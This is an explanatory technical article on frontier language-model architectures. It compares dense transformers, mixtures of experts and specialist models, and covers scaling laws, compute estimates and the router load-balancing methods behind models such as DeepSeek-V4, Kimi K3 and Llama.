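# One large dense transformer, mixtures of experts, specialist models and experimental designs in frontier language models

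## The designs compared, and what developers disclose about them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest published models have between one and three trillion of them. Most current models descend from the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, but they differ in how they use and modify it. Some use every parameter for each token, while others use only a few percent. Some developers train separate models for separate jobs, and some have changed the transformer's layers. These decisions affect what a model costs to train and run, how researchers can inspect it and how regulators can measure it.

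### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer is a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer changes that vector in two steps.

The attention step moves information between tokens. For every token, the layer computes three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of each token up to that point, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it adds to the current token's vector. Token i weights the value of token j by softmax(q_i · k_j / √d), where d is the number of entries in each key vector and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. In the sentence "The bridge closed after inspectors found cracks in it", attention lets the vector for "it" pick up information from "bridge".

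The feed-forward step processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix to widen it, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original width. If the vector has width d and the widened version has the customary width 4d, the two feed-forward matrices hold 8d² parameters, while the four matrices of a standard attention step hold 4d². The feed-forward step therefore holds two thirds of the layer's parameters, which makes it a good place to start when reducing the work a network does per token.

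Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Models split text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison divides the total loss by the number of bytes of text rather than tokens. Amazon reported a loss of 0.1559 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per byte on unseen computer code for the base version of Ergo, which it released in December 2026, and 0.1564 for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A loss of 0.1559 corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for each correct byte. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* notes that both figures are Amazon's own measurements.

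Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and some AI laws use it as a threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates it as 6 × active parameters × training tokens, where the active parameters are those the network uses on one token. For each token, each active parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, as the token passes through the network. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, adds about four more.

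The rule fits real training runs well. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives the compute for two earlier models from Marin, an open model-building project. The first had 129 billion parameters, used 16 billion of them per token and trained on one trillion tokens. The rule gives 0.96 × 10²³ FLOP, and Dial reports about 10²³. The second used 2 billion of its 67 billion parameters per token and trained on ten trillion tokens. The rule gives 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as Dial's figure. Using total parameters instead would overstate the compute eightfold for the first model and more than thirtyfold for the second.

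When a model is in use, each new token needs the keys and values of the tokens before it. The software stores these in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) puts the main part of the cache at 890 bytes per token, 1/437 of the figure for the company's first model. For a text of a million tokens, that is about 0.9 gigabytes, compared with nearly 390 for the first model (calculated from these figures).

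### Dense or sparse, one model or several, and which kind of layer

Public debate often conflates three design choices. One is the network's internal structure, which can be dense or sparse. A dense network uses all its parameters on every token. The usual sparse design is a mixture of experts (MoE), which replaces the single feed-forward part of some or all layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small learned function, the router, picks a few experts for each token. The network's sparsity is the number of routed experts divided by the number used per token. Moonshot AI's report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model that uses 16 of 896 routed experts per token, a sparsity of 56.

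A developer can offer one general model for all tasks or a set of specialist models, each a complete network trained for a domain. A specialist may be dense or sparse.

The kind of layer is a separate choice. A designer can keep ordinary attention, compress what it stores, or replace it in some layers with linear attention, which compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size state. A few experimental designs also generate text differently, for instance by filling in many blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

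DeepSeek-V4 combines these choices in one general model. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the network is still a transformer, made sparse by using mixtures of experts for its feed-forward layers. Its attention design is new. One type of layer merges stored keys and values and lets each token read a selection of the merged entries, while another type merges them far more heavily and lets each token read them all. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 10% of the KV cache of its predecessor V3.2 and 27% of the computation per token.

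DeepSeek used specialist models to train DeepSeek-V4. It first trained separate models for domains such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. It then trained a single student on the student's own outputs to match the specialists' token probabilities, a method known as on-policy distillation. DeepSeek's report also calls these specialists "experts", but they were complete models, while the experts the router chooses among are parts of single layers. DeepSeek-V4 contains no mathematics expert or coding expert for the router to choose. In the first few layers, a fixed formula assigns experts by the token's identity number, regardless of what the text is about. In the sections that follow, "expert" always means a sub-network inside a layer, and "specialist" means a separately trained model.

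Sparsity and attention design can be combined in other ways. Marin 535B-A23B is sparse, using 8 of its 384 routed experts for each token, plus 2 shared experts that process every token. Its attention is closer to established practice, with three layers that attend to a window of 2,048 tokens for each layer that attends to the whole text. Dial had a December deadline and a fixed allotment of 768 Nvidia chips, and he wanted a network similar enough to published ones that later training could use lessons from them. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 is dense and uses ordinary attention throughout.

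### What sparsity saves

DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them on each token. At two operations per active parameter, the arithmetic for one generated token is:

| | Parameters used per token | Operations per token | Storage at 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 98 billion | 0.8 TB |
| Dense network of the same total size | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 0.8 TB |

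The sparse network does about one thirty-third of the computation of a dense network of the same size, but it saves no memory. The next token may need experts that the current one did not use, so the operator has to keep all 1.6 trillion parameters loaded.

These rough numbers leave out the computation needed for attention over the context, which grows with the length of the text and can make up most of the total in older designs. How steeply it grows depends on the layers. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, extending the context from about 4,000 tokens to a million increases the computation per generated token by only a quarter. The comparison also holds total size fixed and doesn't show whether the two networks would predict text equally well, so it doesn't establish a thirty-threefold gain in value for money.

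Four bits per parameter is also slightly too low. DeepSeek stores only the routed experts at that precision. Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion per token, is available in several precisions. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists downloads of 626 gigabytes in a 4-bit format, 1.17 terabytes in an 8-bit format and 2.22 terabytes at 16 bits. The smallest download uses roughly 4.5 bits per parameter, probably because such formats store scaling factors alongside the numbers and keep some parts at higher precision. At that rate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take up about 0.9 terabytes.

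The hardware needed to run a mixture of experts depends on its total number of parameters, not the number active on each token. The parameters that Ergo uses on any one token would fit into about 31 gigabytes at 4.5 bits each, but according to Mint the 4-bit version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 processors and the 16-bit version needs sixteen processors. A mixture of experts therefore suits a data centre serving many users from one copy of the weights better than it suits a person with a single machine.

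### Models with published sizes

Developers who release their models' weights usually publish the models' sizes too. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* listed 102 such models by 5 September 2026, with 270 million to 2.8 trillion parameters. Many of their names include both the total and active parameter counts. For example, "550B-A55B" means 550 billion parameters in total and 55 billion active.

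Several large models have appeared since. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Within days, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*). Marin 535B-A23B finished its main training run of 18 trillion tokens on 5 November. Amazon (2026) announced Ergo on 1 December.

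| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share (arithmetic) | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 3.1% | 2026 (preview) | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | 3.7% | July 2026 | *Kimi K3* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B | 55B | 10% | by September 2026 | Raschka |
| Tencent Hy4-preview | 770B | 49B | 6.4% | by September 2026 | Raschka |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552B, plus 196B of lookup memory | 8B reading, 16B writing | 1.4% and 2.9% of the 552B | September 2026 | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
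| Mistral Large 4 | about 1T | – | – | October 2026 (weights) | Stanciuc |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 535B | 23B | 4.3% | November 2026 (end of pretraining) | Dial |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1T | 55B | 5.0% | December 2026 | eTeknix |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has no separate row because it is the same network as Kimi K3 with further training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls it a post-trained version of Kimi K3, and the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the same total of 2.8 trillion parameters. Further training changes the parameters' values but normally not their number, so the active count should still be 104 billion. The table is a selection and also omits GLM 5.3, Muse Spark Open, Inkling 2 Small and Beam, which appear in Amazon's benchmark comparison.

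Every model for which the table gives both total and active parameter counts uses a tenth of its parameters or less on each token. That share is larger than the share of routed experts used, because attention and other shared parts of the network process every token. Kimi K3, for example, uses 1.8% of its routed experts but 3.7% of its parameters.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is hard to describe with a single active parameter count. The lower half of its layers processes the prompt and computes the keys and values that the upper half needs, so most prompt tokens never go through all the layers. The model therefore uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating text. Its total is also ambiguous. It has 552 billion parameters, plus a separate 196 billion in lookup tables, from which it uses only a few entries at a time. Either 552 billion or 748 billion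 is a defensible total, so anyone comparing models by size has to state which one they use.

Larger models are also not always more capable. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4.1-Flash roughly matches that of V4-Pro on knowledge, reasoning and coding, with about a third of the total parameters. DeepSeek attributes part of the gain to better training data, which the table doesn't cover.

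### What is known of closed models

The great majority of published sizes come from developers who release their models' weights. Raschka's gallery includes three OpenAI models (the early GPT-2 XL and the much later gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) because OpenAI released their weights. It lists no GPT, Claude or Gemini model that is available only as a service.

Google's technical reports on Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 describe both generations as sparse mixtures of experts built on the transformer, but give no total or active parameter counts. The reports don't cover later generations. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss also describes mixtures of experts, but it covers only the two gpt-oss models and is no evidence about the design of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship. OpenAI has not disclosed that design, nor has Anthropic disclosed the designs of its Claude models. Many blogs state flatly that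 Claude is dense or that a particular GPT is sparse, but these claims are guesses unless the developer confirms them.

An outsider may misjudge a model's size from its speed or price. Amazon runs Ergo at over 400 tokens per second on one kind of chip and at 2,200 when it adds a second chip built for generating tokens, with the same 55 billion active parameters in both cases. A person who saw only the speeds might easily take the faster service for a much smaller model. Price is even weaker evidence of size, since it also reflects margins and competition.

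How much the missing information matters depends on how far ahead the closed models are, which varies by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, and Amazon's comparison ranks the three in the same order. On Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, Amazon measured 67.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 61.2% for Opus 5.5 and 35.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest score of any open model. At least for scientific work of this kind, only the developers of the strongest models know their architecture, and conclusions drawn from the disclosed models may not apply to those models.

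## The case for one dense network

Researchers who favour the dense design expect a simple network, given enough computation and data, to overtake more elaborate ones. They want a single network so that what it learns from one task can help with another. They also value simplicity because a simple network is less likely to fail partway through an expensive training run, and because small experiments predict its performance well.

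### General methods and built-in knowledge

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) drew the general argument from 70 years of AI research. He argued that methods that exploit computation end up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher planning a single project treats computing power as fixed, which makes expert knowledge one of the few ways to do better. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes so much cheaper that a simple method that can use more of it wins.

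Sutton's examples include the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go programs followed the same course 20 years later, adding learning from self-play to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

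Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is weaker evidence for dense networks over sparse ones than its popularity suggests. A mixture of experts also learns from data, and in most layers its router learns which experts to pick, so it contains little of the human knowledge Sutton argued against building in. His argument is stronger against dividing the work by subject in advance, such as building one model for law and another for medicine. He also accepted some built-in structure, since the vision networks he praised use convolution, a fixed way of applying the same filter across an image. Experiments are needed to determine which designs keep improving with more computation.

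### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens into vectors. The loss fell smoothly as they increased parameters, data or compute, provided the other two weren't the bottleneck. With ample data, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling N multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Researchers call a fitted formula like this a scaling law.

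The network's shape had little effect on loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This suggests that depth and width don't need careful tuning, but Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape of dense networks only, so the result isn't evidence against sparsity. They also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training data. Loss was higher on this text by a roughly constant amount, but it fell as loss on familiar text fell, which is encouraging for anyone who wants one network to serve many purposes.

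For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a network 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data, but this advice did not last. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model and taken losses from partway through long runs, where they were higher than they would have been if the runs had been planned to stop at that point.

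Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite network, and the third is the penalty for finite training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

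To test the idea, the team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For Chinchilla, N^α is about 4,868, so the size penalty is 406.4/4,868, or 0.083. D^β is about 2,517, so the data penalty is 0.163. Adding E to the two penalties gives a loss of 1.94. The table shows the same calculation for Gopher, and for both models using other researchers' later corrections to the constants.

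| Constants | Model | E | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Published | Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Corrected | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Corrected | Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrects the formula by refitting it to 240 data points recovered from a graph in the original paper. The original team confirmed that Hoffmann's fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error, inflating the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

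Chinchilla still comes out ahead, but its predicted advantage shrinks from 0.057 to 0.026. The correction matters more for the best split between size and data. With compute fixed, making the network 1% larger means training on about 1% fewer tokens, and the split is optimal when the two effects on the loss cancel, at αA/N^α = βB/D^β. For Chinchilla, the two sides are 0.028 and 0.027 with the corrected constants, almost in balance. With the published constants they are 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that a smaller network trained on more data would have been better. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the optimum is about 70 tokens per parameter with the published constants and, with their own, about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team used.

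Chinchilla's measured results don't depend on the fit. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and beat Gopher in 51 of the subjects. It was also a quarter of the size, so it took much less compute to run. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that Chinchilla and Gopher were their only comparison at large scale.

The formula may still change. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's way of linking size and data. On one full set of training runs, this version cut the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds, although its most distant predictions were hardly better than Chinchilla's.

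### Llama 3.1 405B and Meta's change of course

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense network trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta chose the size. Meta trained small models with budgets of up to 10²² FLOP, found the best size at each budget and extrapolated to a budget nearly 4,000 times larger. This predicted a best size of 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. That is twice Chinchilla's ratio, so Chinchilla's method of choosing a size carried over to Llama better than its specific ratio did. Meta also forecast the large model's score on a set of science questions, and the actual score was only slightly higher.

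Meta said it chose a dense network over a mixture of experts "to maximize training stability". When training is unstable, the loss jumps or stops falling, and the team may have to return to a saved copy and repeat the work. Meta was using up to 16,000 processors, and hardware problems were already interrupting training, including 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from their memory. Meta kept the later stages of training simple for similar reasons, avoiding forms of reinforcement learning that it considered less stable and harder to scale. It had tried more complex architectures in preliminary experiments, but judged that the benefits didn't justify the complexity.

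Meta also supported the dense design by pointing out that Llama 3 outperformed Mixtral and Arctic, two mixtures of experts. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 83.6% and the larger Mixtral 76.9%. The models came from different companies and were trained on different data, so the gap is weak evidence about architecture, but it does show that a dense network could compete with the sparse ones of the time.

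Meta switched designs less than a year later. When it announced Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta said that a mixture of experts gives higher quality than a dense network for a fixed training budget. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, almost as many as the dense model, but uses only 17 billion per token. Interconnects' *Llama 4* puts Maverick's training data at about 22 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventeenth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. That figure excludes the compute used to train Behemoth, a two-trillion-parameter mixture of experts that Meta used as a teacher for Maverick.

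Meta never released Behemoth. Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, attributes this to poor performance. No dense counterpart was trained on the same data, so nobody can tell whether sparsity was to blame, and the outcome doesn't confirm that the earlier caution was right.

Meta's experience doesn't settle whether the simplicity of a dense network is worth the extra compute. If a sparse network can reach the same loss with a third of the training compute, a developer who chooses a dense one uses three times as much compute in exchange for stability and simplicity. Researchers have to measure the real ratio by comparing the two designs at equal compute, and judge from developers' experience with large sparse runs how much stability those runs give up.

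### Where a dense network is easier to run

Because sparsity saves no memory, a dense network's clearest practical advantage is on small devices. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) notes that Maverick keeps all its experts loaded. At 4.5 bits per parameter, it takes up 225 gigabytes, while a dense network with the same 17 billion active parameters would need less than 10. Maverick would normally be the more capable of the two, but a laptop that can load the dense network may not have enough memory for Maverick.

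Longer training can make up for some of a small network's weakness. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. By the usual rule, that took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Chinchilla itself. The same compute could have trained a network of about 77 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. That larger network would probably have reached a lower loss, but Meta chose a model that costs about a tenth as much to run.

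Dense networks also suit servers that handle a small group of users at once. To generate text, a processor has to read the parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. With a dense network, it can read the weights once and apply them to every user's next token. In Maverick's sparse layers, each token goes to one shared expert and one of 128 routed experts. If the router chose evenly and at random, 32 simultaneous tokens would go to about 28 different routed experts, so the processor would read almost one routed expert per token. A busy data centre can gather enough tokens to share each read among several of them, but an office server often can't. This disadvantage doesn't apply to a single user, because the processor reads only the experts chosen for that user's token.

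The memory needed for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a customer's own data, again depends on the total number of parameters. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the weights and the information for updating them, or 272 gigabytes for a dense 17-billion-parameter network and 6.4 terabytes for Maverick. Methods that use less memory train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, but they still have to load those weights.

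A sparse network can still run at home. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next stores 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) measured its memory use at 51 gigabytes on his own setup. A desktop with plenty of memory but a modest processor may well run it faster than a dense network half its size.

### Recent dense releases

Most recent dense models are small. Of the ten main releases that Raschka reviewed from January and February 2026, the eight large ones are mixtures of experts. The other two are conventional dense models with about 3 billion parameters each. Nanbeige 4.1 3B has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and can run on a laptop. Cohere's Tiny Aya, with 3.35 billion parameters, covers many languages and comes in versions for different regions.

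Mistral has continued to build much larger dense networks. Its coding model Devstral 2, from December 2025, has 123 billion parameters. Mistral promoted it as much smaller than its competitors and suitable for customers who want to run or fine-tune a model on their own machines. It also offered a 24-billion-parameter version for consumer hardware. Mistral Medium 3.5 followed in April 2026 with 128 billion parameters, and according to LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5* it runs on four processors. These are arguments for a model that takes up little memory, but Mistral adopted DeepSeek's sparse design for the larger Mistral Large 3.

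A dense network saves memory but needs more arithmetic per token. Medium 3.5 uses all 128 billion parameters on every token, while Kimi K3 uses 104 billion despite storing about 22 times as many. An operator with few processors may accept the extra arithmetic, but one serving millions of users will find it expensive.

### Whether tasks help or hinder one another

Medium 3.5 also replaces Mistral's separate reasoning and coding models with a single set of weights. LabIndex lists it at 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with the 72.2% that Mistral reported for the specialised Devstral 2. Merging the models evidently didn't ruin the coding. But Medium 3.5 is newer than Devstral 2, and Raschka suspects that the test no longer separates strong models well, so we can't conclude from the scores that training on other tasks improved its coding.

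Llama 3 gives a more direct hint that large general networks need less specialised training. When Meta gave partly trained models a final round of training on mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and by 6.4% on the harder MATH set, while the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved on either. Meta took this as a sign that the large model could already reason well enough without this training. The large model may have had little room to improve on GSM8K, where the finished version scored 96.8%, but it still had room on MATH, where it scored 73.8%.

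Meta was less confident about adding speech. It trained a separate speech encoder and an adapter to feed the encoder's output into Llama 3, but left the language model's own parameters unchanged because further training on speech might have harmed its other abilities. The combined system outperformed the dedicated speech recognisers Whisper and SeamlessM4T on all of Meta's recognition tests. Llama 3's knowledge of language may have helped with speech, but Meta did not test what would happen if training on both tasks changed the same parameters.

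The case for one general network therefore needs evidence that the benefits of sharing a network across tasks outweigh the interference between them. A fair experiment would vary only whether the tasks share a network, giving each task the same data and compute either way.

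## The case for a mixture of experts inside one network

Like a dense network, a mixture of experts can serve every task with a single set of weights, but it lets a developer set the model's size and its computation per token separately. The case for it rests on the claim that what a model can store depends on its total parameters, while the arithmetic for each token depends only on the active ones. To hold more facts, a dense network has to do more arithmetic on every token, including tokens that need none of those facts.

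Two models from South Korea's sovereign AI programme show the separation of storage from computation in practice. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a network with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. The developers chose that size to hold as much knowledge as their hardware allowed while still answering quickly. For the successor, they raised the number of routed experts from 192 to 256. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the new total as 688 billion parameters, an increase of a third, but 33 billion are still active, so the arithmetic per token hardly grew.

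DeepSeek's two V4 models offer some support for the claim about storage. V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, does worse than the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on tests of knowledge, and *DeepSeek-V4* attributes this to its smaller size. On reasoning tasks, V4-Flash does about as well if it can write out more reasoning first. But V4-Flash also has fewer active parameters (13 billion against 49 billion), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of total size.

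### Origins

Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton proposed mixtures of experts in 1991. They trained several small networks, the experts, together with a gating network that weighted their outputs. An expert that did better than the others on an example got more weight on similar examples and learned more from them, so the experts gradually divided up the problem. In an experiment from the same period, Hampshire and Waibel trained six experts to recognise speech sounds from six Japanese speakers, and five of the experts each specialised in one speaker. Every expert ran on every example, so these early mixtures saved no computation.

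In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues at Google saved computation by running only the few experts with the highest scores. Google's Switch Transformer (2021) used a single expert per token and had more than a trillion parameters. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, made the design popular among open models. It had 46.7 billion parameters and used two of the eight experts in each layer. In January 2024, DeepSeek published DeepSeekMoE, which uses many more experts and makes each one much smaller. Most large open models now follow this design.

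### How a layer routes a token

The router and the experts receive the token's vector x after attention has updated it. The router holds one vector for each expert, and the expert's score is the dot product of that vector with x. The layer keeps the k highest scores, converts them into weights that add up to one, and runs only those k experts. It then adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight:

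y = Σ w_e · FFN_e(x), summed over the chosen experts

Finally, the layer adds y to x and passes the result on.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 for some token, and k is 2. The layer runs experts 1 and 2 on this token and skips experts 3 and 4. Softmax over the two selected scores gives expert 1 a weight of e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0), or 7.39/10.11, which is 0.73, and expert 2 a weight of 0.27.

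If the layer had applied softmax to all four scores before choosing, experts 1 and 2 would have had weights of 0.64 and 0.23, or 0.87 together. Some models use these weights without rescaling them to sum to 1. Vector Institute's *Mixture-of-Experts* points out that the layer's output then shrinks whenever the scores are spread evenly over many experts, because most of the weight belongs to experts that didn't run.

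Many recent models use a sigmoid instead, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. In the example, experts 1 and 2 would get 0.88 and 0.73, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues chose this method for a 400-billion-parameter model from the American start-up Arcee because it keeps the router's scores more stable (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026).

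The router is tiny. In Kimi K3, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), it is one matrix that turns a vector of 7,168 numbers into 896 scores. The matrix has about 6.4 million parameters, while the routed experts in the same layer have nearly 30 billion. The router chooses experts separately for each token in each such layer, so neighbouring words can go to different experts, and so can the same word in different sentences.

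### Why routers collapse, and the remedies

Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. At the start of training, some experts score slightly higher by chance. They process more tokens and improve faster, so the router scores them even higher, while the rest get too few tokens to catch up. Li, Jin and colleagues give this as the standard account of expert collapse. A collapsed layer wastes the parameters it was meant to add. It also leaves the processors that hold unused experts idle, as Han and Zhong (2025) note in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*.

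The oldest of the common remedies for uneven routing is an auxiliary loss, a penalty added to the ordinary training loss. Its usual form is α Σ F_e P_e, where F_e is the share of assignments that went to expert e, P_e is that expert's average share of the router's scores, and α sets the penalty's strength. In the four-expert layer, the sum would be 4 × ¼ × ¼, or 0.25, if the router spread its tokens and scores evenly, and 2 × ½ × ½, or 0.5, if it divided them equally between experts 1 and 2. F_e is based on counts, so a tiny change in the parameters usually doesn't affect it. Training therefore reduces the penalty through P_e, by lowering the scores of busy experts.

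But the penalty pulls the router away from the experts that predict the text best. Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, added the penalty to a 7.5-billion-parameter model that they were already balancing by another method. After 100 billion training tokens, the average loss on six benchmarks was 0.685 bits per byte with the penalty and 0.657 without it. They trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

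Google's early models also limited each expert's load. With 1,000 tokens, four experts and two choices per token, an even share is 500 tokens per expert, and a 25% margin raises the limit to 625. If 800 tokens select expert 1, it processes 625 and drops the other 175. If both of a token's experts drop it, its vector passes through the layer unchanged. The limit makes the computation predictable, but whether a token's chosen experts process it then depends on the other tokens in its batch. By 2026 most large models had stopped dropping tokens, according to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

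In 2024, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek found a way to balance the load without relying on a penalty. The layer adds a bias to each expert's score when choosing experts but leaves it out when computing weights. After every training step, the software raises the bias of each underused expert by a fixed amount and lowers the bias of each overused one. The table shows the effect of giving expert 3 a bias of 1.2.

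| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Weight without bias | 0.73 | 0.27 | – | – |
| Score for selection with bias | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −1.0 |
| Weight with bias | 0.87 | – | 0.13 | – |

Expert 3 displaces expert 2, but its weight still comes from its original score of 0.1. It therefore gets some training on this token without much effect on the output. DeepSeek-V4 changes its biases by 0.001 per step, so expert 3 would need about 900 steps to overtake expert 2. DeepSeek also kept a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

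The step size is hard to choose. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that small steps correct an imbalance slowly, while large ones overshoot and make the load swing back and forth. Quantile balancing, which Moonshot AI used for Kimi K3, needs no step. The method comes from a blog post by Su Jianlin, available in English as *MoE World Tour*, which treats balancing as an assignment problem. If m tokens each need k of n experts, the aim is to find the assignment with the highest total score in which every expert serves exactly mk/n tokens. Neitemeier and colleagues prove that one bias per expert is enough to produce this assignment, apart from ties.

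The software calculates the bias each expert would need to be among the top k for each token. Neurohive describes a small case with eight tokens, four experts and one expert per token, where the experts start with 4, 3, 1 and 0 tokens and should have two each. Suppose the unused expert would need a bias of 0.2 to be chosen for one token, 0.5 for a second and 0.9 for a third. Any bias between 0.5 and 0.9 then gives it exactly two tokens. The software sets every expert's bias this way after each batch and uses the new biases on the next one. Because all the biases change at the same time, the load takes a few steps to even out.

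A layer that is well balanced over a whole batch can still be badly unbalanced within smaller groups of tokens. Neitemeier and colleagues improved quantile balancing by computing the exact quantile over the whole batch instead of averaging estimates from different processors. In the worst layer, this cut the load on the busiest expert from 92% to 74% above an even share. But in the smaller groups of tokens that processors handle together, the busiest expert still had more than six times an even share. A fixed bias can't correct this, since one group may overload an expert that the next group hardly uses. Moonshot dealt with the problem in Kimi K3 by copying busy experts onto other processors during training, so that every processor handled the same number of tokens.

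None of these methods assigns an expert to a subject such as law or chemistry, although many people imagine that they do. Balancing can even make experts appear specialised. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) examined Kimi-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, and counted 144 experts that served only image tokens. Removing the balancing bias reduced the number to 53 without changing the model's behaviour. Experts may still respond to regular patterns in text, and developers can alter training to encourage specialisation by subject, but this is not part of the standard recipe.

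### Small, shared and compressed experts

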